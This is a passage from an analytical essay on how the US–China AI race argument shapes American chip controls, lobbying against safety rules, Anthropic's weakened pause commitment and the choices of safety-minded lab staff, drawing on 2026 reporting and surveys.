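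Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thought the race could be won either by reaching superintelligence first or by making the open-weight model on which everyone else builds, and that Amodei's plan would endanger both. A company can't recall a model that millions of people have downloaded, so Leavy expected rules about testing and recall to discourage American open-weight models. China was already ahead in open-weight models. People had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three billion times in six months, and developing countries were coming to depend on them.

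Leavy's point about open-weight models is the more persuasive, because it holds however long the American lead at the frontier is. A country can have the best closed models and still lose developers who want free ones. But that is a contest for customers and influence, and losing it would not give China the military dominance that Amodei fears.

The most detailed reply to the charge is Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), published by the research group Forethought. Parrack argues that the United States can slow its research without falling behind China because its main advantage is computing power, of which it has about nine times as much. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Extra chips bring diminishing returns in research, so this might make the American lab's research about 1.9 times as fast when the two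 have equally capable models. If the United States slowed down for safety until its lead was gone, it could then match China's pace with part of its computing power and use the rest to run AI across the economy and the military.

Parrack also thinks pacing might not slow development much. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and more careful work might have avoided some of that. Slower development would also give the labs time to improve their security, and without that improvement China could steal the whole lead overnight.

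Parrack's case depends on the export controls continuing to work, and he considers what would happen if they failed, or if China pooled its chips in one national project while American companies kept theirs separate. The ninefold advantage counts all American companies together, so a single American lab would have a much smaller advantage over such a project, or none. Still, Zuckerberg's claim about a single month looks hard to defend if the American advantage in chips is anywhere near as large as Parrack says.

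Even if the United States can safely slow down for a while, it would eventually need China to slow down too. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, as Amodei's plan would seem to do. He wants the United States to threaten to throttle China's AI development to get a deal that slows both countries.

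Lifland thinks it would take many years of slower progress to make the risk from superintelligence very small, far longer than the American lead. He therefore supports the pause that Amodei rejects. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume, going as slowly as it could without losing.

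## How governments and lobbyists use the race

In their essays, the executives asked Washington for chip controls, data centres and lighter rules, and since 2021 Washington has pursued all three, citing China. Officials agree that the United States must stay ahead but disagree about what it must be ahead in, which explains much of the difference in policy between successive administrations.

### From a commission's warning to chip controls

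In a 2021 report, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, made an early official case for the race. It warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans" and called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon AI spending, more federal research money, closer ties between the military and AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. Transformer finds that the report also influenced who carried out the policy. Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission, was among a small group whose work led to the Biden administration's chip controls.

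Those controls came in October 2022, and later rules covered more chips and more Chinese companies. The last of these rules, the AI Diffusion Framework, was meant to stop Chinese firms from getting the same hardware through other countries.

Some of the thinking behind the controls came from people worried about AI safety. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay highly critical of the policy, traces it to "compute governance", the idea that governments can control AI development by controlling chips. AI alignment researchers had popularised this as a way to prevent misuse by anyone. The essay argues that the target narrowed to China around 2021 and 2022. Matheny had studied existential risk at Oxford. The essay also quotes Amodei warning in 2017 that a US–China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". So a few safety-minded people helped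 turn rivalry with China into policy, although the policy they chose held China back without requiring any American lab to hurry.

Despite the race with China, the Biden administration issued an executive order that made American AI companies report basic safety information, as Arbel and Tokson note.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory body, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI, with multi-year contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Altman had used almost the same phrase in 2015 for the lab that became OpenAI. Unlike the export controls, the commission's proposed programme was meant to speed up American development.

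### The same rival, the opposite chip policy

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, the same day that DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, which had "hamstrung" American companies regardless of whether China would do the same.

Vice President JD Vance took this message to the AI summit in Paris that February. He said that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and warned that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for surveillance and propaganda. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes both remarks. On another occasion, Vance said that if the United States paused for safety, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

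That July, the White House turned the message into a programme with its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race". The plan called for removing regulatory barriers, approving data centres faster, discouraging state AI laws and buying more AI for the government, especially the military. It also aimed to get other countries to adopt American AI.

The last of these aims reversed the reasoning behind Biden's chip controls. Many of Biden's officials thought the goal was AGI, so every advanced chip sold to China might shorten the American lead. Several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was close. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For Sacks, winning meant that the world "runs on the American technology stack". If the goal is market share, a chip that Nvidia can't sell in China is a sale for a Chinese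 competitor. Sacks argued that it was better to have Chinese AI running on American chips than to push China into making its own.

Each policy follows reasonably well from its own idea of what the winner would gain, but an official who says only that the United States must beat China has not given a reason for either policy.

The Trump administration has also been inconsistent. In April 2025 it banned sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, and a month later it withdrew Biden's Diffusion Framework. It later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 to China. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that Chinese firms were copying America's closed models and that the answer was more open-source American AI (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). Less than three weeks later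 he warned about powerful Chinese open models "without guardrails that can be imported anywhere in the world", a drawback American open models would share.

### How a rival becomes a reason against a rule

Companies were using China against regulation well before anyone was selling chatbots. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. The argument usually goes like this:

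1. The country that leads in AI will gain a lasting advantage over the other.
2. A safety rule costs time or money, so it slows down the companies that have to follow it.
3. Chinese companies don't have to follow it, so they gain whatever American companies lose.
4. Losing the lead would do more harm than the accidents or misuse that the rule might prevent.
5. The rule therefore endangers national security, and its supporters have to prove that it doesn't.

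The second step is true of almost any rule, so the argument is easy to reuse. A ten-year pause and a requirement to publish a safety policy both impose some burden, and the argument counts against both unless someone asks how large each burden is. Scott Alexander estimates that the main safety bills of 2025 would shorten the American lead by three to six days. Campaigns against regulation seldom offer their own estimate. The third step also leaves out the rules that Beijing imposes on its own labs.

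California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to test them for safety before release. The website stopsb1047.com, which Andreessen's investment firm paid for, urged Californians to write to their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. His main stated objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their uses were. The campaign may have helped create pressure for a veto, but Newsom's stated reasons don't show that fear of China decided it.

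The next campaign was national, for a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 as part of a large budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing that month, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European style regulations". The head of a technology trade group called the moratorium "important in the race against China", and advertisements for it carried the line "we can't let China get the upper hand". The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran its own advertisements about the race on Facebook and television. Its chief executive said a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance to surge ahead.

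Companies have a reasonable complaint about having to follow fifty different state laws, but it does not depend on China. It also supports passing a single national law, which the moratorium did not provide. Invoking competition with China made the complaint sound urgent and gave legislators who disliked the companies a reason to help them.

Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The moratorium is a counterexample, since the Senate removed it from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

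The industry then put more money into elections. In August 2025, Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, the OpenAI founder who had written in 2018 that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies, launched a super PAC called Leading the Future. A super PAC is a political fund that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with the candidates. Leading the Future raised more than $100 million before the 2026 midterms and promised to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

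Much of this history comes from an article in Transformer, which discloses there that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving that works on catastrophic risks. The foundation also funds the Tarbell Center, where the article's author is a resident journalist. It has supported research groups that favoured Biden's chip controls, once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. A publication with this backing might be expected to be hard on companies that fight safety rules, though the article does name its own funder among those who influenced Biden's policy. The funding matters less for the slogans and the vote, which can be checked elsewhere, than for the article's judgement that the race is overstated.

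### Does the argument always mean less control?

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the belief that countries must give up safety oversight to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, he accepts for the sake of argument that AI is a contest between countries and asks whether deregulation would help a country win it. He thinks it would fail for three reasons:

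- **Leads don't last.** The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.
- **Rules cost little.** Clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment, so removing them may not speed anyone up.
- **Deregulation makes countries less secure.** It makes cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term and bioweapons easier later, and in the long run it encourages countries to release AI that they can't control.

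If both countries follow the same reasoning, each drops its safeguards because of the other and both end up in more danger.

His first reason is less decisive than it looks, because a supporter of racing could answer that a few weeks matter precisely because the lead is short, especially if recursive self-improvement is about to begin. The second reason relies heavily on research about environmental regulation, where companies had decades to adapt. It doesn't have to be entirely true, though, because there is little to gain from repealing safety rules if they cost very little, as Alexander's figures suggest.

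The China argument has not always produced deregulation. The October 2022 controls were among the most intrusive technology rules the United States had written in years, and they cost American companies sales. In November 2026, Trump's Commerce Department issued another rule, on remote access to American AI technology, according to *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). Anthropic had asked the government to close gaps that included the renting of chips in foreign data centres. Biden's officials badly wanted to beat China, and at the same time they ordered American labs to report on safety.

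The government's June 2026 ban on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models served as a domestic safety rule, although it was imposed under export-control law, which is meant for foreign rivals. The ban lasted a couple of weeks. The government feared that people could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards, according to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. It used export controls because it had no AI safety law to use.

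In most of these cases, fear of China led to stricter rules about who may have American technology. It has seldom led to stricter rules about how American companies build it, and Biden's reporting order shows only that such rules can coexist with that fear. Abiri's thesis describes safety oversight under Trump well, but as a general account of how the race argument affects government, it omits the chip controls, the largest policy the argument has produced.

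### The replies to the slowdown call

On 8 September 2026, four days before Amodei published his essay on pacing, Bessent said there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026)). Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the administration then "flatly rejected" the industry's calls to slow down and cited the race with China.

Trump gave two reasons for rejecting an AI slowdown. He wanted to keep the US lead over China, and he said the danger wasn't real. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying that "negative forces" were raising "things that won't happen". The next day he phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference, and called the warnings a hoax. He also wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a strong and smart president.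 Someone who believes the danger is a hoax has no reason to slow down even if China is far behind, so it is hard to tell how much the China argument influenced his position.

On 26 September, two days after his summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said the United States was "leading China by a lot" and would not be "putting on brakes". He also rejected working with China on the technology, saying "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)). Aschenbrenner and Amodei had both argued that a country with a comfortable lead could use some of it for safety. Trump thought the United States had such a lead and took it as a reason not to slow down. Bessent, who feared losing the lead, also wanted to keep going. If a large lead and a small one are both treated as reasons not to slow down, the size of the lead doesn't determine whether to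 slow down.

On CNN, Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, rejected an emergency AI moratorium "because China will overlap us" (*Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race*, 2026). Hakeem Jeffries, the leading House Democrat, wanted Congress to act quickly to slow development. Johnson also said that Congress knew less about AI than the companies did and that the companies disagreed about what the guardrails should be. But he added that AI companies could halt their work whenever they liked (Phifer, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*, 2026). Sacks similarly told the labs to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". When Bessent was asked in October about executives who feared losing control of their models, he answered, "Well, then they should slow down" (Brown, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system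 with China*, 2026).

These answers don't fit well with the China argument. If American labs lose three months, China gains three months whether Congress ordered the delay or the labs chose it. Johnson could reply that one cautious company slowing down would delay the country much less than a moratorium on all of them, but the heads of the four biggest American labs had just endorsed slowing down together. The officials seem to have objected to government compulsion at least as much as to the delay.

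They were also answering a somewhat different question from the one the executives had asked. Amodei wanted an antitrust exemption so that American competitors could agree on safety measures. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, describes the companies' problem as a kind of prisoner's dilemma between Anthropic and OpenAI, in which China plays no part. Sacks did address the request, but he dismissed it as a plan to form a cartel.

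Officials also had an economic reason to dislike a slowdown. AI stocks fell in the days after Amodei's essay, and Martin cites a projection that spending on AI infrastructure could reach 2.5% of US GDP in 2027. With midterm elections less than two months away, the US government might have resisted a slowdown regardless of what China was doing.

### From rejection to voluntary promises

The administration's position softened somewhat over the next few weeks. On 29 September, Trump brought the heads of the leading AI companies to the White House, where they signed a voluntary accord. Johnson described it as a promise of strong internal controls and of internal and external review, and spoke of balancing safety against "maintaining our edge over China" (*Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026)). That morning he had told CNBC that he opposed blanket moratoriums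 because of China, but that "a little oversight, little transparency, a little external auditing" would calm people's nerves (*Speaker Johnson* (2026)). So even Johnson thought some checks were light enough to be compatible with the race, though he left it to the companies to adopt them.

Bessent told Axios that the administration wanted "safe acceleration". Government reviews of new models remained voluntary under an order Trump signed in June, but Bessent said officials could step in if a lab pressed ahead despite safety concerns. He planned to propose that the United States and China notify each other when something went wrong with AI, and thought Beijing would agree. He also said the country had concentrated on a "hard scramble to the frontier" and needed to worry more about defending critical systems. His emphasis had changed noticeably since the previous month, when he said that nothing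 else would matter if China pulled ahead.

On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Bessent as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). It has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do (Wasinger and Yang, 2026, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*). Counting from the announcement, its report is due around early February 2027.

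In early December 2026, federal law still did not require AI companies to test their most powerful models for safety. Federal rules on China were getting stricter but remained hard to enforce. Huang told Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws, although about $10 billion worth of its restricted chips had reportedly reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military. Nvidia's board had dismissed him in November and reinstated him 11 days later, after what it called input from "senior levels of the United States government". Trump said he had felt very strongly that Huang should come back. The Commerce Department issued its remote-access rule during those 11 days.

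## Has the framing made safety-motivated staff more willing to accelerate?

Jacob Coxon, who built AI models at Anthropic until he resigned in September 2026, has said that fear of China can help to justify pushing ahead, as can fear of OpenAI. Officials who refuse to slow AI down also usually cite China.

Such a fear could lead a safety-motivated person to speed up AI development. She might join a frontier lab, or stay at one and help make its models more capable. She might also accept her employer weakening a safety promise.

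### Joining a frontier lab

Fear of China could explain why a researcher works at a frontier lab rather than at a university or nonprofit, but it can't explain why she chooses Anthropic over OpenAI or why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI.

In his November essay, Amodei writes that he came into AI in 2014 hoping to speed up medical research, and that by 2016 he was working on AI's risks. The lack of easy answers left him with the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". He answered that a careful company could lower the risks for the whole industry, which is the counterfactual argument without reference to any country. He brings up authoritarian states only later in the essay, when he explains why he opposes stopping or pausing. His September essay, however, had made them part of the company's founding dilemma.

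Amodei's argument for joining works only if careful building makes a large difference. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, has said he does safety research there because he hopes it will make human extinction, or something similarly bad, less likely. Someone can hold that view without thinking the lab should hurry, as long as they believe the lab will build powerful AI with or without them.

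Amodei says that Anthropic's responsible practices drew many of its recruits. Those practices set it apart from the companies the recruits turned down, which were presumably mostly American. So he is describing competition between American employers, in which China gives no company an advantage over the others.

Liu Shengyu, who chose DeepSeek partly because he distrusted Anthropic, is still the clearest case of someone whose choice of lab was influenced by the rivalry between the two countries. An American counterpart would be a safety researcher who joined a frontier lab because she feared DeepSeek. Neither Amodei nor Marks gives a similar reason for taking his job.

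### Coxon's resignation and the replies

Coxon announced his resignation in a series of posts on X on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years researching pretraining, the stage when a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, after working at OpenAI. Whatever his motives for taking those jobs, his work was to make models more capable, so he is more useful as a witness to his colleagues' reasoning than as an example of a safety researcher who changed course.

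He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, but for different reasons. He said many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" (quoted by CTech). He said people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he asked other lab researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway". In effect, he was asking them to stop acting on the counterfactual argument.

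Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, and he was leaving the industry altogether. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that he did not call the work fake.

"Nobody else" could mean OpenAI, a Chinese lab or anyone at all. Coxon was more specific in an interview with Axios the next day. Curi and Caputo quote him as saying it "sometimes feels like there's maybe excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which can help to justify pushing ahead. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about the future, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in its oversight.

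This is direct testimony, from someone who had just left a safety-minded lab, that fear of China helps make going faster seem justified there. But he hedged it with "sometimes" and "maybe", and he named OpenAI before China. He didn't describe any decision that would have gone differently without China. He had also seen no compromise on safety, so his account can't show that China caused one.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to have one.

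Stanciuc infers from this reply that Hubinger has decided the reasoning about competitors is good enough to keep working under. Hubinger may well think so, but in the reply as Stanciuc quotes it, he only confirms the danger and the lack of a plan. He gives no reason for staying and doesn't mention China or OpenAI.

Writing in a personal capacity, Marks said that AI developers continue despite the risk because of commercial incentives and a belief that they are racing against "less responsible AI developers that will abuse the technology or develop it less safely". He named no company or country, and although the fear of abuse fits an authoritarian government fairly well, the fear of unsafe development could apply to a careless lab anywhere. He added that more senior employees were generally more worried. If he is right, the people with the most say over the pace of development are continuing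 despite being worried about AI.

Even Amodei broadly agreed with Coxon, telling CNN on 13 September, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" (quoted in *I Agree With Jacob*, a personal blog post by paddo, 2026). The blogger points out that they agreed about the danger but disagreed about the remedy. Coxon had written that fixing the problem might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, while Amodei's pacing plan, published the day before the interview, did not include a halt.

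China is part of this disagreement, because authoritarian states are one of Amodei's reasons for refusing to stop. He also expects great benefits from AI and thinks it can be built safely. So it is hard to say how much difference China makes, even for the person at Anthropic who has written most about it.

### Staying to do capability work

Nobody in the September exchange described a safety researcher moving to capability work because of China, and the transfers Anthropic announced later that autumn moved staff into safety work. Amodei says in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) that the company had moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

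Management made these decisions, so they are weak evidence of what any one employee wanted. They also followed months of incidents in which AI systems attacked real companies, which gave Anthropic good reasons of its own to make them. Still, if fear of China had been drawing people out of safety work at Anthropic, that fear was not strong enough by then to stop the company from moving more than 100 people into safety work.

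Safety-motivated staff also have a reason to do capability work even without a rival, because they hope more powerful models will help make later ones safe. Pachocki repeated this hope two days before Coxon resigned. Marks describes a similar plan, "insofar as there is" one, in which AI systems become good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align today's models.

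A researcher who accepts this idea could improve a model's abilities and sincerely regard it as safety work, even if every frontier lab were American. The idea is also very convenient for companies that want to sell more powerful models, which is a reason to be suspicious of it but not to attribute it to the race with China.

The rivalry that Coxon complained about was mostly between the two companies he had worked for. In PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he describes them as focused on beating each other. Huamani (2026), writing for the Associated Press, adds that both companies are also trying to outpace Chinese developers. An engineer who stays late to finish a model may be thinking of both contests, and may not know which one motivates her to stay.

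### Anthropic's weaker promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a conditional promise to pause AI development and deployment, which had appealed to many people worried about AI. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. For example, a model that could help someone make biological weapons would need stricter protection against misuse and theft. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that Anthropic would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

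The third version of the policy dropped this commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- **The tests were ambiguous.** Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials took so much time that more powerful models were available before they ended.
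- **The political climate was against regulation.** Anthropic had hoped that models reaching a dangerous level would persuade governments and other companies to act together, and this had mostly not happened.
- **One company could not meet the highest requirements alone.** Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

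An Anthropic executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor also reported the remark.

Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention China. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, contains the company's fullest statement of the reasoning. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument applies whether the developers with the weakest protections are Chinese or American. Anthropic conceded that this scenario had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

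China may have affected the decision indirectly. Anthropic complained that policy had shifted towards "AI competitiveness and economic growth", and the politicians and lobbyists who brought about that shift had constantly cited China. The race argument could have weakened Anthropic's promise without persuading anyone who worked there, by making Congress less likely to impose binding rules on all the American labs. The third reason also involves foreign governments, because they might steal the models. Both routes are plausible, but the ambiguous tests would have been a problem anyway.

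The policy replaces the old pledge with commitments that depend on what competitors do. These commitments concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or that have dramatically accelerated AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
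| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed to do so |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

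The first commitment requires a clear lead, which Anthropic would not have in a close race. One careless competitor is enough to cancel the second, the promise to match other labs' caution. Even if OpenAI and Google were both very careful, a reckless Chinese lab just behind them would free Anthropic from having to match them. A reckless American lab would have the same effect, so Anthropic could have written exactly the same policy in a world without Chinese AI.

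China matters more to whether all the labs could stop together. An Anthropic report, discussed in an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, argued that a pause by one lab would achieve much less than a joint one. A meaningful pause would need well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with a way to verify it, and Fudan's analysts take this to mean that both the United States and China must take part. If the American labs all agreed to stop, fear of China would still be a reason to continue, even though their rivalry with one another no longer would be.

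None of this shows that safety-motivated employees accepted the weaker promise, whether because of China or for any other reason. Employees don't vote on changes to the policy. Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer propose them, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. A safety researcher who stayed after February may have agreed with the change, or may have disliked it but thought she could do more good inside the company than outside.

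Anthropic gave up the obligation to pause in certain circumstances but kept the option of slowing down. In April it added that it might pause even in situations that the table doesn't cover. In November it announced a voluntary training delay, which Amodei described as proactive. He said the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January.

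### What surveys have measured

Researchers have tested what arms-race messages do to the American public. In GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in 2019, all the participants first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles, chosen at random:

1. The first argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
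2. The second warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
3. The third gave the same warning, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Everyone then considered two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

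On average, people weakly agreed with both, and their answers to the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). The article in favour of staying ahead of China had little effect, while the second article reduced agreement with military investment by 27%.

That result doesn't show that race framing is harmless. The people who saw no article had still read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment could measure only what an argument for winning adds once people already believe there is a race. It was also about military spending, and the participants were not AI researchers.

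*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Baobao Zhang and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers who had published at leading conferences, a closer match to safety-motivated staff. They had little trust in Chinese technology companies and moderate trust in most Western ones, which would make the race argument easier to accept. But they also had little trust in national militaries, and they trusted international and scientific organisations the most. A strong majority wanted the field to give AI safety research a higher priority. The survey predates ChatGPT, and it didn't test whether a threat from China would change what researchers were willing to build.

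There is much better recent data on the general public. *What Americans think about the global AI race* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults conducted between 22 and 28 June. In it, 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, 34% thought it somewhat important, and 22% thought it not too important or not important at all. Asked which country was more advanced, 36% chose China, 12% chose the United States, 18% thought they were about equal, and a third were not sure. Officials and Anthropic, by contrast, had been saying that the United States was several months ahead.

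These figures are not a reliable guide to what lab staff think. Among adults under 30, 26% thought American leadership was extremely or very important, compared with 56% of those aged 65 and over. Support was higher among people with a bachelor's degree (50%) than among those without one (39%). Lab researchers tend to be both young and highly educated, so the two patterns conflict in their case. They also know far more than most people about how the models compare.

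None of these surveys isolates the effect of the China argument on people who work at frontier labs. A researcher could isolate it fairly simply by telling half of a group of lab employees that the closest competitor was an American lab and the other half that it was Chinese, then asking whether they would support delaying a model by three months for safety work. If the second group was less willing to delay, China would be the reason. The case would still be hypothetical, and people might decide differently with a real launch and colleagues waiting on them.

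### Other reasons to keep building

Pay could explain why someone stays at a lab, regardless of their views on China. Anthropic employees must work there for six months before their shares vest, and Coxon left two months before his would have. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", though he still owned equity in OpenAI. Employees who stayed had a lot of money at stake. In September the company was reportedly planning a listing that could value it at nearly $2 trillion, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November.

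Money doesn't explain everything the staff did, however. While their employer was preparing to sell shares, Hubinger and Marks said publicly that AI might cause human extinction, which would be odd if they cared only about the share price.

Competition between American companies better explains the pace of the work. Marks put commercial incentives first in his list. On 28 August, eleven days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI had started training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. Karpf notes that Anthropic was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A short delay threatens either company's position far more than it threatens the American lead over China. Investors don't always punish delay, though. Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher when it announced its six-week delay, although one morning's trading is weak evidence of what investors will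 reward.

An employee who believes in Anthropic's mission may want to outrun OpenAI, China or both, and one way to tell is to ask what would make her willing to slow down. A law that slowed all the American labs equally should satisfy her if she mainly distrusts OpenAI, but should worry her if she mainly fears China, unless it also bound Chinese labs or the American lead was long enough to absorb the delay. Marks, who signed the July 2026 letter from lab employees in favour of being able to slow down, seems closer to the first position, though he may hold some of both.

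Some of the doubters have also left. Mrinank Sharma, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, writing in a letter quoted by Gizmodo that the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises". Several other prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in the months before its shares began trading, and some argued that the company had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement.

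Whenever someone leaves a lab because they think it is moving too fast, the share of remaining staff who are comfortable with its pace rises. If researchers surveyed Anthropic's staff in 2025 and again in 2027 and found more support for racing China, the reason might only be that the doubters had left. To find out whether the argument had changed anyone's mind, they would have to question the same people both times, including those who had left.

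## What the framing adds to the cost of speaking out

A researcher who wants to criticise her lab in public would have plenty to lose even without a race with China. Much of what would make her criticism worth hearing is confidential. Part of her pay comes in shares, which she may forfeit by leaving early, as Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic. If she wants to stay in the field, only a few companies can offer her similar work.

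Companies can make it harder for employees to speak out. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report. It would have had the same interest in protecting its reputation even without Chinese competitors.

Rivalry with China could add to these ordinary risks. Opponents can accuse a critic of helping Beijing, officials can treat a disagreement as a security problem, and employees from abroad may be in a less secure position.

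### Accusations of helping China

The best-documented accusations of helping China were against Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to slow AI development. On 29 April 2026, he held a discussion at the Capitol about the danger of losing control of AI. Two of his four guests were Chinese. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor, chairs an expert committee on AI governance backed by China's science ministry, and Zeng Yi runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. They joined online, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). The other two guests were the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher David Krueger.

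The attacks on Sanders began before the event. Treasury Secretary Bessent criticised him for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. Fox News quoted Republican congressman Pat Harrigan, who said Sanders wanted to give China "a seat at the table", and a conservative commentator who called the senator a communist looking to the Chinese Communist Party for leadership. Senator Dave McCormick told Fox the panel was "crazy", citing Chinese espionage and theft of intellectual property. The head of the Meta-funded American Edge Project said Chinese propaganda was trying to stop Americans from building data centres and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it", according to Transformer. Two weeks later, Townhall's *Herr Platner Is Taking Democrat Credibility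 Down With Him* (2026) suggested that "one might wonder whose side he's really on".

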